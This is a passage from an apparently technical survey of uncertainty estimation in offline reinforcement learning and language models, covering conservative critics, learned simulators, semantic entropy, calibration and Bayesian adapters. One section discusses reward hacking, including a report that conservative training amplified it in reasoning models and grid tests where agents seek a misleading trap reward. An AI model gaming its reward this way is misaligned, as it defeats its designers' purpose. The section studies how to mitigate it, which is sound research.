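CQL's penalty depends on how rarely the record contains an action and ignores how well the critic could predict that action's value. CQL therefore discourages pushing a lever slightly harder than in the record, even when that would obviously work a little better. An and colleagues found that EDAC chose a wider range of actions than CQL did, which probably explains some of EDAC's lead on mediocre data. But an ensemble learns little about bad actions when the record contains only expert behaviour, because no critic has seen one. Ghasemipour and colleagues therefore added a CQL-style penalty to MSG, and their best 64-critic agents used it in five of the six ant mazes, so disagreement between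 critics can't take all the credit for those results.

*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) reduces CQL's excess pessimism by using targets that span several recorded steps. The more steps a target spans, the less it relies on the critic's value estimates for unrecorded actions. Kim and Oh report consistent and significant gains over single-step methods on D4RL. Their method also uses no uncertainty estimate.

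### Learned simulators

An agent can also learn to predict what its actions do and then practise inside that learned simulator. PETS, which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains an ensemble of networks that each predict the next state as a mean and a noise variance. It simulates many candidate action sequences through different members of the ensemble, takes the first action of the best sequence, and then plans again from the new state.

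Errors compound in a long simulation. If each step multiplies an error by 1.2, the error is 2.5 times as large after five steps and about 9,100 times as large after 50. MBPO, from Janner and colleagues (2019), therefore starts many short simulated runs from states the agent visited in the real environment, and trains the policy on the results. It also keeps collecting real data, which exposes the simulator's false predictions, and retrains the simulator on that data.

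MOPO adapts MBPO to a fixed dataset. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) describes MOPO as a single round of MBPO: train the simulator once, then train the policy inside it. With no second round to correct the simulator, a policy could learn to exploit its mistakes. MOPO therefore subtracts a penalty from every simulated reward:

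$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

where $u$ is the estimated uncertainty. With $\lambda = 2$, a simulated reward of 5 at an uncertainty of 3 becomes −1. *MOPO* (2020) proves that the resulting policy does about as well as any policy that keeps to regions of low uncertainty. The proof needs $u$ to track the simulator's true error, which nobody can measure without the real environment, so practical versions substitute a heuristic.

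Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared these heuristics. MOPO uses the largest noise that any member predicts. MOReL, a similar method from the same year, uses the largest distance between two members' means. The ensemble standard deviation combines both kinds of information. An invented example with three members shows how much the choice matters:

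| Situation | Predicted means | Predicted noise | MOPO | MOReL | Ensemble standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known but random | 4, 4, 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar | 2, 4, 6 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 4 | 1.64 |

Later accounts tend to blur the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the uncertainty in MOPO-style methods as typically epistemic, and *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the largest predicted noise as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The formula for the largest predicted noise, however, estimates aleatoric uncertainty.

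### Disagreement and the simulator's true error

Lu and colleagues compared each penalty with the learned simulator's true error in two tests. In the transfer test, they trained the ensemble on one dataset and tested it on data that other policies collected with the same robot. In the exploitation test, they trained policies in the learned simulator without any penalty, picked the policies whose returns the simulator most overestimated, and replayed their actions in the true environment. The table gives rank correlations between penalty and error.

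| Penalty | HalfCheetah, transfer | Hopper, transfer | HalfCheetah, exploitation | Hopper, exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest noise (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Largest distance (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

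Disagreement tracks true error, but on the HalfCheetah it does so less well when a policy has learned to exploit the simulator, which is when the penalty matters most. The last two penalties are nearly useless on that robot.

MOPO's penalty works surprisingly well even though it estimates noise. One likely reason is that these robots move in a deterministic physics engine. There is no real noise to learn, so the noise estimates can reflect only the networks' errors. In a random environment, the penalty would also apply to familiar actions whose results vary.

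The penalties correlate more closely with the simulator's errors than with distance from the data. An ensemble can be confident far from the data, and its predictions there are sometimes accurate. Lu and colleagues also found that much longer simulated runs usually helped if the penalty was larger, whereas MBPO uses short runs.

The weight $\lambda$ remains hard to choose without live trials. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* avoids a single choice by treating predicted return and uncertainty as separate objectives, which yields a range of policies from optimistic to pessimistic. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) trains ten simulators and bases its caution on a pessimistic subset of five. Its predicted returns stayed below the true ones, and jumps in disagreement coincided with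 drops in estimated value. Making the method more pessimistic, with a smaller subset or with more simulators for the same subset size, never improved performance.

Most of this evidence comes from simulated robots. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) used a MOPO-style penalty on real robots, with ensemble disagreement indicating which predictions were unreliable.

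### Risk is not ignorance

Distributional reinforcement learning predicts how an action's total reward may vary. QR-DQN, a 2018 version of DQN, does this by estimating quantiles. For the 10% quantile, an outcome above the current estimate raises it with weight 0.1, and an outcome below lowers it with weight 0.9, so the estimate settles where 10% of outcomes are lower.

A risk-averse agent can use these quantiles to avoid bad outcomes. A common objective is the conditional value at risk, the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes:

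$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha F^{-1}(\tau)\, d\tau$$

where $F^{-1}(\tau)$ is the $\tau$ quantile of the total reward. Suppose a robot's usual route always returns 10, while a shortcut returns 13 nine times in ten and −12 otherwise. The shortcut has the better average, 10.5. Over the worst 20% of outcomes it averages only 0.5, so an agent that maximizes this objective keeps to the usual route.

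With pessimistic critics, the robot would take the shortcut if the dataset contained thousands of trips along it, because the critics would all estimate its average return at 10.5 and there would be no disagreement to subtract. A single distributional critic might predict a narrow range of returns around 15 for a bridge that no robot in the dataset has crossed, and a robot with a risk-averse objective would then cross it. An agent that must avoid both known and unknown hazards can use an ensemble of distributional critics, with separate penalties for the bad tail of returns and for disagreement between the critics.

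Results on Atari games show that predicting a distribution doesn't by itself prevent overestimates. Kumar and colleagues trained agents on 1% of the experience that a DQN agent had collected. QR-DQN scored 7.9 on Breakout and 384 on Q\*bert. With the CQL penalty added, it scored 61.1 and 14,012. QR-DQN chose actions by their average predicted return, so these results don't test risk aversion. With 10% of the experience, the penalty mattered less, and QR-DQN scored higher without it on Asterix (189 against 156).

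### When the dynamics change

D4RL tests a policy in the same simulated environment that produced the data, so a high score doesn't show how the policy would handle a worn motor or a slippery floor. Critic disagreement does not reliably detect such changes, because the state and action may both be familiar while the result is new, and the critics would still agree on the old value. With a learned simulator, the robot can at least compare the predicted result with the actual one, but only after it has acted.

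Robust methods choose in advance the policy that does best in the worst environment of a plausible set. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) shows that uncertainty penalties on a learned simulator correspond to a softer version of this problem. For many methods without a simulator, including IQL, the environments in the corresponding set differ only in their rewards. These methods guard against unrecorded actions, but the equivalence does not imply that they guard against changed dynamics, such as a slippery floor. Robust planning protects against a change only if the set includes it, and Kumar and colleagues note that robust methods tend to be very conservative.

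### Discounting uncertain rewards

All these forms of caution treat the recorded rewards as correct. If the reward is wrong, an agent may find behaviour that scores well but defeats the designer's purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative offline training amplified reward hacking when reasoning models were later trained online.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes trusting values less when either the critics or the human raters disagree. The method, UARD, divides an action's estimated value by a number that grows with both kinds of disagreement. With the paper's settings, an action's score is

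$$\frac{\mu}{1 + \sigma_m + \sigma_h}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of five critics, $\sigma_m$ their standard deviation and $\sigma_h$ the standard deviation of three raters' rewards. A value of 9 with both deviations at 1 shrinks to 3, while a value of 5 with both at 0.1 shrinks only to 4.2.

The formula doesn't work properly for negative values, because uncertainty makes a bad action look better. For example, an action worth −9 with the same high uncertainty rises to −3. Singha's convergence proof also covers a simpler method, in which the discount applies to the reward and stays fixed while the values change.

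The main tests use small grids where the reward is 10 for reaching the goal, −0.1 for each step, and 4 for entering a trap, although the designer wants the agent to avoid traps. On a 6 by 6 grid with one trap, ordinary Q-learning visited the trap 16.2 times per episode late in training, and UARD visited it about zero times. On a 10 by 10 grid with three traps, UARD made 274 trap visits over the last 100 episodes, against 4,290 for DQN, a reduction of 93.6%. CQL did no better than DQN, as expected, because the traps did give a reward of 4 and CQL has no mechanism for discounting a reward that the data confirm.

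These visit counts differ from those in another table in the paper, which gives 10 and 141 for the same grid and period. On the small grid, UARD's true return was −4.0, exactly the score of an agent that wanders for all 40 steps without reaching the goal. The agent seems to have learned to avoid the trap but not to reach the goal. Singha also reports a gap of 3.2 between observed and true return, although the two averages, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1.

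The raters were simulated, and one was programmed to be much noisier at the traps (a standard deviation of 1.0, against 0.2 elsewhere), so the raters tended to disagree most in the places the agent should avoid. Discounting by critic disagreement alone still cut trap visits from 16.2 to 4, so the result doesn't depend entirely on that design. But real raters may all like the same misleading behaviour, in which case its reward would not be discounted.

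On a simulated two-legged walker, UARD's return stayed near 110, while two standard methods reached about 350. Singha attributes the higher returns to agents exploiting the physics engine, because a reference policy trained to move smoothly had a return of 108. Well-trained agents usually reach returns in the thousands on this task, so a return of 350 could equally come from an agent that is still learning to walk.

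## Uncertainty in language models: token probabilities, sampled answers and stated confidence

An image classifier spreads its probability over a fixed list of classes, so its confidence in an answer is a single number. A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a softmax over many thousands of possible tokens and picks one. The model therefore has a predictive distribution for every token, but none of these distributions gives the probability that the finished answer is true.

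Token probabilities are hard to convert into confidence in an answer because answers vary in length and many wordings share one meaning. An unclear question can also have several different right answers. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) trace variation in a model's output to the prompt, the weights, the token distributions and the decoding procedure that picks the tokens. Apart from the ensembles, recalibration and conformal sets that developers have carried over from vision, most uncertainty methods for language models leave the weights alone and use the other three sources.

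### Token probabilities

The probability of a whole answer $y$ with $L$ tokens, given the prompt $x$, is the product of its token probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

This sequence likelihood takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed every factor. But each extra token can only lower the likelihood, so ranking answers by it penalizes long ones. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer has a likelihood of 0.81 and a 20-token answer has a likelihood of 0.12.

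The usual correction is to average over the tokens. Perplexity does this on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\Bigr)$$

Perplexity is 1.11 for both answers, the inverse of 0.9. But averaging can hide a low probability on the word that matters most. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and writes a 20-token sentence in which "Sydney" has a probability of 0.3 and every other token 0.99. The average (geometric) probability per token is 0.93, whereas it would be 0.3 if the model had answered with the single token "Sydney". MARS, one of the methods that Ou and colleagues review, gives more weight to the tokens that contribute most to the meaning.

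None of this accounts for different wordings of the same answer. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.4, "It's Canberra" 0.3 and "The capital is Canberra" 0.3. All of the probability is on the same fact, but no single answer scores above 0.4.

### Grouping sampled answers by meaning

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds up the probability of all the wordings that share a meaning:

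1. Sample several answers to the same question, for example ten, by drawing each token at random according to its probability.
2. Check pairs of answers for mutual entailment. One answer entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A separate, smaller network trained on this task usually makes the judgment.
3. Put answers that entail each other into one group.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups.

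Requiring entailment in both directions keeps a vague answer, such as "a city in Australia", from joining the groups for both "Canberra" and "Sydney". It can also split a group needlessly, because "Canberra, founded in 1913" entails "Canberra" but is not entailed by it.

Suppose the ten answers all have different wordings. If each wording counts as a separate outcome with a probability of 1/10, the entropy is $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits. But seven of the answers mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne, so the semantic entropy is

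$$-(0.7\log_2 0.7 + 0.2\log_2 0.2 + 0.1\log_2 0.1) = 1.16 \text{ bits}$$

If all ten answers had meant Canberra, the entropy of the wordings would still be 3.32 bits, but the semantic entropy would be zero. This example counts answers, whereas the original version of semantic entropy weights each answer by its sequence likelihood, which requires access to the token probabilities.

Graph measures avoid the all-or-nothing decision about whether two answers match. Lin and colleagues proposed several in 2023. They treat $m$ sampled answers as the points of a graph and give each pair a similarity $w_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. The simplest measure, Deg, is one minus the average similarity:

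$$U_{\text{Deg}} = 1 - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_{ij}$$

If similarity is 1 within each of the three groups and 0 between them, Deg is $1 - (49 + 4 + 1)/100 = 0.46$, which is the chance that two answers drawn at random with replacement differ in meaning. NumSet counts the groups, so it equals 3.

EigV is a count of meanings that can be fractional. It sums $\max(0, 1 - \lambda_k)$ over the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of the graph's normalized Laplacian, a matrix computed from the similarities. Like NumSet, it gives 3 for three cleanly separated groups. It counts two answers with a similarity of 0.5 as 1.33 meanings, whereas NumSet would give either one or two.

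These measures work through any interface that returns text, but they need more computation. Ten samples take about ten times as much generation as one answer, and the samples must then be compared.

### Asking the model how sure it is

A user can also ask the model for its confidence, often as a percentage given along with the answer. Another method, P(True), shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of the token "True" as the score. This introduces a second source of error, because the model may write a good answer and then misjudge it.

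Stated percentages can be far off on difficult questions. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, records models' stated confidence as well as their accuracy. The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces results that Scale AI published in May 2026:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44% | 38% |
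| Muse Spark | 41% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 47% |

The calibration error here is the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, which gives large gaps extra weight. Most of the first models tested on the exam had calibration errors above 70%, so stated confidence has become better calibrated. These figures overstate miscalibration in everyday use, because the exam includes only questions that earlier models had failed.

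### Training a model to admit doubt

One explanation for this overconfidence is that tests reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right then gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

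$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ exceeds $t$. With a threshold of 0.75, a mistake loses three points. Answering then gains 0.2 points on average at a probability of 0.8, but loses 2.6 at a probability of 0.1, so abstaining is better.

This scoring rule rewards abstention but doesn't require the model to state a number. RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), from Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, does. The model writes an answer and a confidence $q$, and receives the reward

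$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. The second term is the squared error from the Brier score, so stating the true probability pays best. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is $p^2 - (q-p)^2$. With an honest $q$ it increases with $p$, so the model has no reason to choose a worse answer whose chances are easier to judge. At $p = 0.6$, a stated confidence of 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, and a confidence of 1 earns 0.20.

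Damani and colleagues found that this reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy, even on tasks outside the training set. Ordinary training with a right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse. The method needs questions with answers that a program can check, and it does not guarantee that a model will be equally well calibrated when it gives a legal opinion or a medical explanation.

SaySelf, which Ou and colleagues describe, trains a model to explain its doubt as well as state its confidence from a single answer. The training uses summaries of where several sampled chains of reasoning conflict. Reinforcement learning then penalizes confident mistakes.

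### A comparison of 21 methods

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a 2024 study by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, made semantic entropy well known. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping by meaning and 0.698 for P(True). The models tested are now several generations old.

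In June 2026 Ou and colleagues compared 21 methods on newer, mostly small models: Qwen3 with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3. The tasks were trivia questions (TriviaQA), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and 164 Python programming problems (HumanEval). The four small models answered each task once directly and once after writing out their reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 only answered directly, and just seven of the methods could run on it because its interface did not provide the internal values the others need.

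Deg and EigV had the best average rank, with and without reasoning. The ranking combines seven metrics, including AUROC, expected calibration error and the Brier score. Two of the seven, the areas under the accuracy-rejection and risk-coverage curves, add up to about 100% in every row of the results, so the ranking counts one measurement twice.

The AUROCs show that the best choice depends on the model and the task. BSDetector combines agreement between sampled answers with the model's rating of its own answer.

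| Method | Qwen3-4B, trivia, direct | Qwen3-4B, trivia, reasoning | Llama-3B, trivia, direct | Llama-3B, trivia, reasoning | Qwen3-4B, mathematics, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.847 | 0.654 | 0.597 | 0.604 | 0.664 |
| Perplexity | 0.821 | 0.638 | 0.606 | 0.602 | 0.601 |
| Stated probability | 0.731 | 0.741 | 0.518 | 0.549 | 0.727 |
| P(True) | 0.858 | 0.695 | 0.487 | 0.493 | 0.715 |
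| Semantic entropy | 0.753 | 0.862 | 0.814 | 0.827 | 0.735 |
| NumSet | 0.757 | 0.878 | 0.831 | 0.844 | 0.860 |
| Deg | 0.757 | 0.882 | 0.836 | 0.856 | 0.872 |
| BSDetector | 0.760 | 0.773 | 0.528 | 0.529 | 0.930 |

When Qwen3-4B answered trivia questions directly, sequence likelihood beat every sampling method and needed only one answer. With Llama-3B, sequence likelihood was barely useful and P(True) was no better than guessing, while agreement between samples worked well. A score that needs little compute may therefore work on one family of models but not on another.

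When models reason before answering, sampling-based methods gain the advantage. Sequence likelihood fell ten places in the overall ranking, and Ou and colleagues suggest that the varying length and style of the reasoning add noise to token-based scores. The mathematics results support this. NumSet and semantic entropy both group answers by meaning, but semantic entropy also weights them by likelihood, and it scored 0.735 against NumSet's 0.860. The gap was about as large for Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3B. The likely cause is the length bias of sequence likelihood, which returns when answers contain long working.

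Methods designed specifically for reasoning ranked near the bottom, including Topo-UQ, which compares the structure of different chains of reasoning, and four versions of CoT-UQ. Another graph measure, Ecc, also ranked low, but its AUROC was often around 0.2, far worse than random. Reversing the score's sign would turn 0.2 into 0.8, so the score contains some information, and its low rank may reflect how the experiment used it.

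No method was reliable on programming problems. The AUROCs were uncertain by about five points because there were only 164 problems. Deg scored 0.449 on Qwen3-4B with reasoning, where chance is 0.5. A network trained on entailment between sentences probably can't judge well whether two programs are equivalent, since programs that look quite different can do the same job.

### Lower uncertainty in larger models

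Ou and colleagues also averaged uncertainty over each dataset, measuring it with semantic entropy, EigV, NumSet and BSDetector. In both the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families, the larger model tended to be more accurate and to have lower average uncertainty. They call this an empirical scaling law and conclude that larger models tend to be better calibrated.

The evidence covers only two sizes per model family, none above 4 billion weights, which is too little to establish a law. Lower uncertainty also doesn't guarantee better calibration, because uncertainty may fall faster than the error rate. When the Llama models answered mathematics problems directly, the calibration error of their stated probabilities was 0.34 for the smaller model and 0.75 for the larger one.

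Ou and colleagues report that, averaged over their metrics, the methods did better on DeepSeek-V3 than on the small models for trivia and mathematics. That average also calls for caution, because several of the metrics improve automatically when a model answers more questions correctly. AUROC does not improve automatically in this way, and for trivia Deg's AUROC was only 0.573 on DeepSeek-V3, compared with 0.757 on Qwen3-4B and 0.836 on Llama-3B. None of the seven methods exceeded 0.582 on DeepSeek-V3.

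### When the model repeats its mistake

DeepSeek-V3's result may be due to it giving the same wrong answer each time. Sampling methods measure how much answers vary, so they can't detect an error that the model repeats in every sample, however many are drawn. If a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Sydney" ten times, its semantic entropy and Deg are both zero, as they would be if it had correctly answered "Canberra" ten times.

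The AUROC gives a rough idea of how often this may have happened. If a score only records whether the samples disagreed at all, its AUROC is

$$\frac{1 + (\text{share of wrong answers flagged}) - (\text{share of right answers flagged})}{2}$$

An AUROC of 0.573 then means disagreement flagged wrong answers only about 15 percentage points more often than right ones. This is an approximation because Deg has more than two possible values. Sampling with little randomness would have a similar effect.

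For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues limited their claims to what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. They excluded errors that a model makes consistently because it learned something false. Token probabilities and stated confidence can miss these errors too. If the training text often called Sydney the capital of Australia, the model can assign "Sydney" a high probability and report 95% confidence. Detecting the mistake takes evidence from outside the sampled answers, such as a retrieved document, a model trained on different data, or perhaps a probe of the model's internal activity.

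Conversely, a model may answer a question correctly once but fail when asked again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants.

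Each of the five models got at least one right answer in every family when allowed several tries, so they didn't lack the ability. Small error rates add up over repetitions. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all the models, and longer reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

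As with the harder exam, the selection of questions affects the results. Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries, so these models are probably more reliable on easy questions in general than on this selection.

Sampling should work well for detecting these errors, because the answers vary. But repeating one prompt can miss a mistake that appears only when someone rephrases the question or changes a detail. Self-Prompting Uncertainty Quantification, another method in the review by Ou and colleagues, therefore varies the prompt and combines the answers. It is better suited to rephrased questions than to the variants in Kelly and colleagues' test, where a changed detail may change the right answer.

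### Requests that leave something out

Sampled answers can disagree because the question is ambiguous, even when the model has the relevant knowledge. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, give the example "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" The date depends on the country, and the user hasn't named one. Ten samples could contain three dates, each correct in some country, and the semantic entropy would be the same as if the three dates were guesses. According to a 2020 study that they cite, 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries, are ambiguous in similar ways.

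The task itself can also be unclear. If $t$ is the task that the user has in mind, the model's distribution over answers is an average over the possible tasks:

$$P(y \mid x) = \int P(y \mid t)\, P(t \mid x)\, dt$$

Suppose a user writes "shorten this report", and the model gives equal probability to a one-paragraph summary and a light edit. Even if it could do either perfectly, it has one bit of uncertainty about what to write. It would also have one bit if it gave equal probability to two birth years for an obscure poet. The user can resolve the first uncertainty by clarifying the request, but probably can't resolve the second, which requires a search.

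Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty breaks down here. Given only the words typed so far, the uncertainty about the missing country is irreducible. It becomes reducible if the model can ask a question, and irreducible again once the model decides to stop asking. They also argue that more training data can't remove this uncertainty, because only the user has the missing information.

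They therefore want agents to learn during the conversation by asking useful questions. An agent could estimate how much each possible question would reduce its uncertainty about the answer, and ask only if the gain justifies the interruption. Too many questions drive the user away. If the agent asks none, it must either cover every case in a long, vague answer or make an unstated assumption that the user may never discover. It also has to consider what the user is likely to know. This matters most for people who find it hard to specify a task precisely, such as young students, whom current benchmarks mostly leave out.

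In a 2024 study, the best model tested, a version of GPT-3.5, recognized ambiguous questions with 57% accuracy, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Human annotators rated only 53% of the follow-up questions as helpful. Developers have long since replaced that model, so the figures are a poor guide to current agents.

When an agent is still uncertain after any questions, Kirchhof and colleagues want its answer to list the competing possibilities, explain why the agent can't choose between them and describe what would settle the matter. "It came out in mid-November 2001 in Britain and the United States, but later in some other countries" is more useful than a date with "60%" beside it. Such an explanation could still mislead if the model just repeats a list of options common in its training text. Kirchhof and colleagues suggest a test similar to the one for conformal sets, which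 checks that the list is as short as possible while still covering everything the model rates as likely.

They also consider the objection that an agent might learn when to ask questions from ordinary conversation records, without any special method. They accept this for standardized exchanges, such as a customer-service agent filling in a form, but an agent that copies the pattern blindly may ask for something the user has already provided.

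The case against expressing confidence as a single number applies mainly to conversations with people. If another program has to decide whether to accept an answer, comparing a calibrated number with a threshold is simpler than interpreting a paragraph. People may do worse with the number, because some blindly trust an answer once its stated confidence is high enough.

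## Which vision and reinforcement-learning methods work on language models

Most of the scores in the last section keep a language model's weights fixed. Researchers have also applied older methods from vision and reinforcement learning, which vary the weights, correct the probabilities, calibrate a threshold or use uncertainty to guide an agent. Each method had to change because language models have billions of weights and write free text.

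### Moving the ensemble into an adapter

A deep ensemble of large language models is rarely practical. LLaMA-13b, a model with 13 billion weights, takes up 25 GB, so an ensemble of five would take up 125 GB. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, kept one copy of the model and trained five adapters for it. The usual kind of adapter, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves each large weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two thin ones:

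$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 8, then $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W_0$. An adapter for LLaMA-13b takes up 30 MB and loads in a tenth of a second. Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so every member initially behaves exactly like the pretrained model.

On six sets of multiple-choice questions, averaging five adapters usually gave better accuracy and calibration than using one. Monte Carlo dropout helped only slightly. The five-adapter ensemble still did poorly when training data was scarce. With 411 training questions in science and mathematics, it was right 41% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.40. A very strong penalty on large weights in $B$ did more than the ensemble to prevent extreme overconfidence, and combining the two worked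 best.

The main weakness is that the ensemble members share a base model. Suppose pretraining led that model to assign a high probability to "Sydney" as the capital of Australia. Training five adapters on a few thousand unrelated questions would not correct this, so all five members would repeat the mistake and their disagreement would be close to zero. In their survey, Gillis and Trappenberg credit only ensembles of fully separate networks with the strongest uncertainty estimates. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) found that disagreement among fine-tuned copies of one language model was only weakly correlated with error. They suggested that the copies were too similar because they started from the same pretrained model.

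The adapters still differ somewhat. In one experiment by Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph, shuffling the training data contributed more to the ensemble's gain than the adapters' random starts. Fort and colleagues had found that random starts contributed more for image classifiers trained from scratch. Keeping the members' predictions close to the base model's could eliminate the gain.

Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs carried over poorly to language models. In two tests with questions from outside the training set, confidence had an AUROC of about 0.5 or less, which is no better than chance. This is probably because the model could answer many of the new questions. Language models are pretrained on a large part of the internet, so a question that is absent from the fine-tuning data may still be covered by the pretraining data.

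### Bayesian adapters

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) introduces Laplace-LoRA, which fits a Gaussian to the weights of one ordinary trained adapter. The full curvature matrix is too large even for the roughly 6 million adapter weights of Llama2-7B, so the method approximates it layer by layer with products of smaller matrices. It also treats the logits as linear in the adapter's weights near their trained values, so the Gaussian over weights becomes a Gaussian over logits. Sampling from the Gaussian over logits takes much less computation than running the whole model repeatedly.

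BLoB, from Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, is the variational network of Blundell and colleagues applied to an adapter. It learns a mean $M$ and a standard deviation $\Omega$ for every entry of $A$, and uses

$$W = W_0 + B(M + \Omega \circ \varepsilon)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is fresh random noise and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. The matrix $B$ stays an ordinary matrix. If $B$ were random too, its noise would disturb the pretrained model from the first step, when $B$ should be zero. Leaving it alone also halves the extra memory.

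Training-free Bayesianization (TFB) adds noise to an adapter that has already been trained. In *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) use binary search to find the noise level that changes the loss on a set of examples by a chosen tolerance, such as 0.3%. The adapter's update to the weight matrix is the product of two smaller matrices, $B$ and $A$. They add noise to $A$ and scale it so that the resulting noise in the weight matrix is equal in every direction the adapter can change. For example, if $B$ stretches one direction by 2 and another by 0.5, noise in $A$ of 0.005 in the first direction and 0.02 in the second becomes 0.01 in both.

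Shi and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this search is equivalent to variational inference with some weight on the prior. The tolerance replaces that weight, so the developer's choice of 0.3% partly determines how large the method's uncertainty estimates are.

The table gives ECEs that Wang, Shi and colleagues measured on Llama2-7B.

| Dataset | Training questions | One adapter | Three adapters | Laplace | BLoB, 10 samples |
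|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small (pronoun puzzles) | about 600 | 0.298 | 0.285 | 0.042 | 0.094 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | about 2,200 | 0.131 | 0.126 | 0.333 | 0.036 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | about 5,000 | 0.126 | 0.153 | 0.087 | 0.038 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | about 10,000 | 0.032 | 0.096 | 0.013 | 0.014 |

Using three adapters hardly helped, perhaps partly because the program averaged their logits instead of their probabilities. Laplace is hard to judge from these figures because it failed on ARC-Easy here, but Yang and colleagues reported an ECE of 0.054 for it on the same dataset and model. BLoB was the most consistent, although it was more accurate on three of the four datasets when it used only the mean weights, without sampling.

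TFB's gains were smaller when it started from an ordinary adapter. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the ECE from 0.070 to 0.051 on ARC-Easy and from 0.098 to 0.072 on OpenBookQA. When it started from BLoB's mean weights, it reached 0.024 and 0.027. Much of the benefit therefore came from how BLoB had trained the adapter.

Newer versions are designed to reduce the overhead. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) report that *Bayesian-LoRA* reduces ECE by up to 84% with about 1.2 times the usual training resources, on models with 7 to 30 billion weights. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) makes only the rank uncertain, by learning which of the adapter's few components should be active. *BaLoRA* (Coscia, Löwe and Welling, 2026) lets the noise depend on the input. When it was used to predict an electronic property of porous materials, its uncertainty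 estimates tracked the model's errors more closely than those from an ensemble of adapters.

### Ten passes or one divisor

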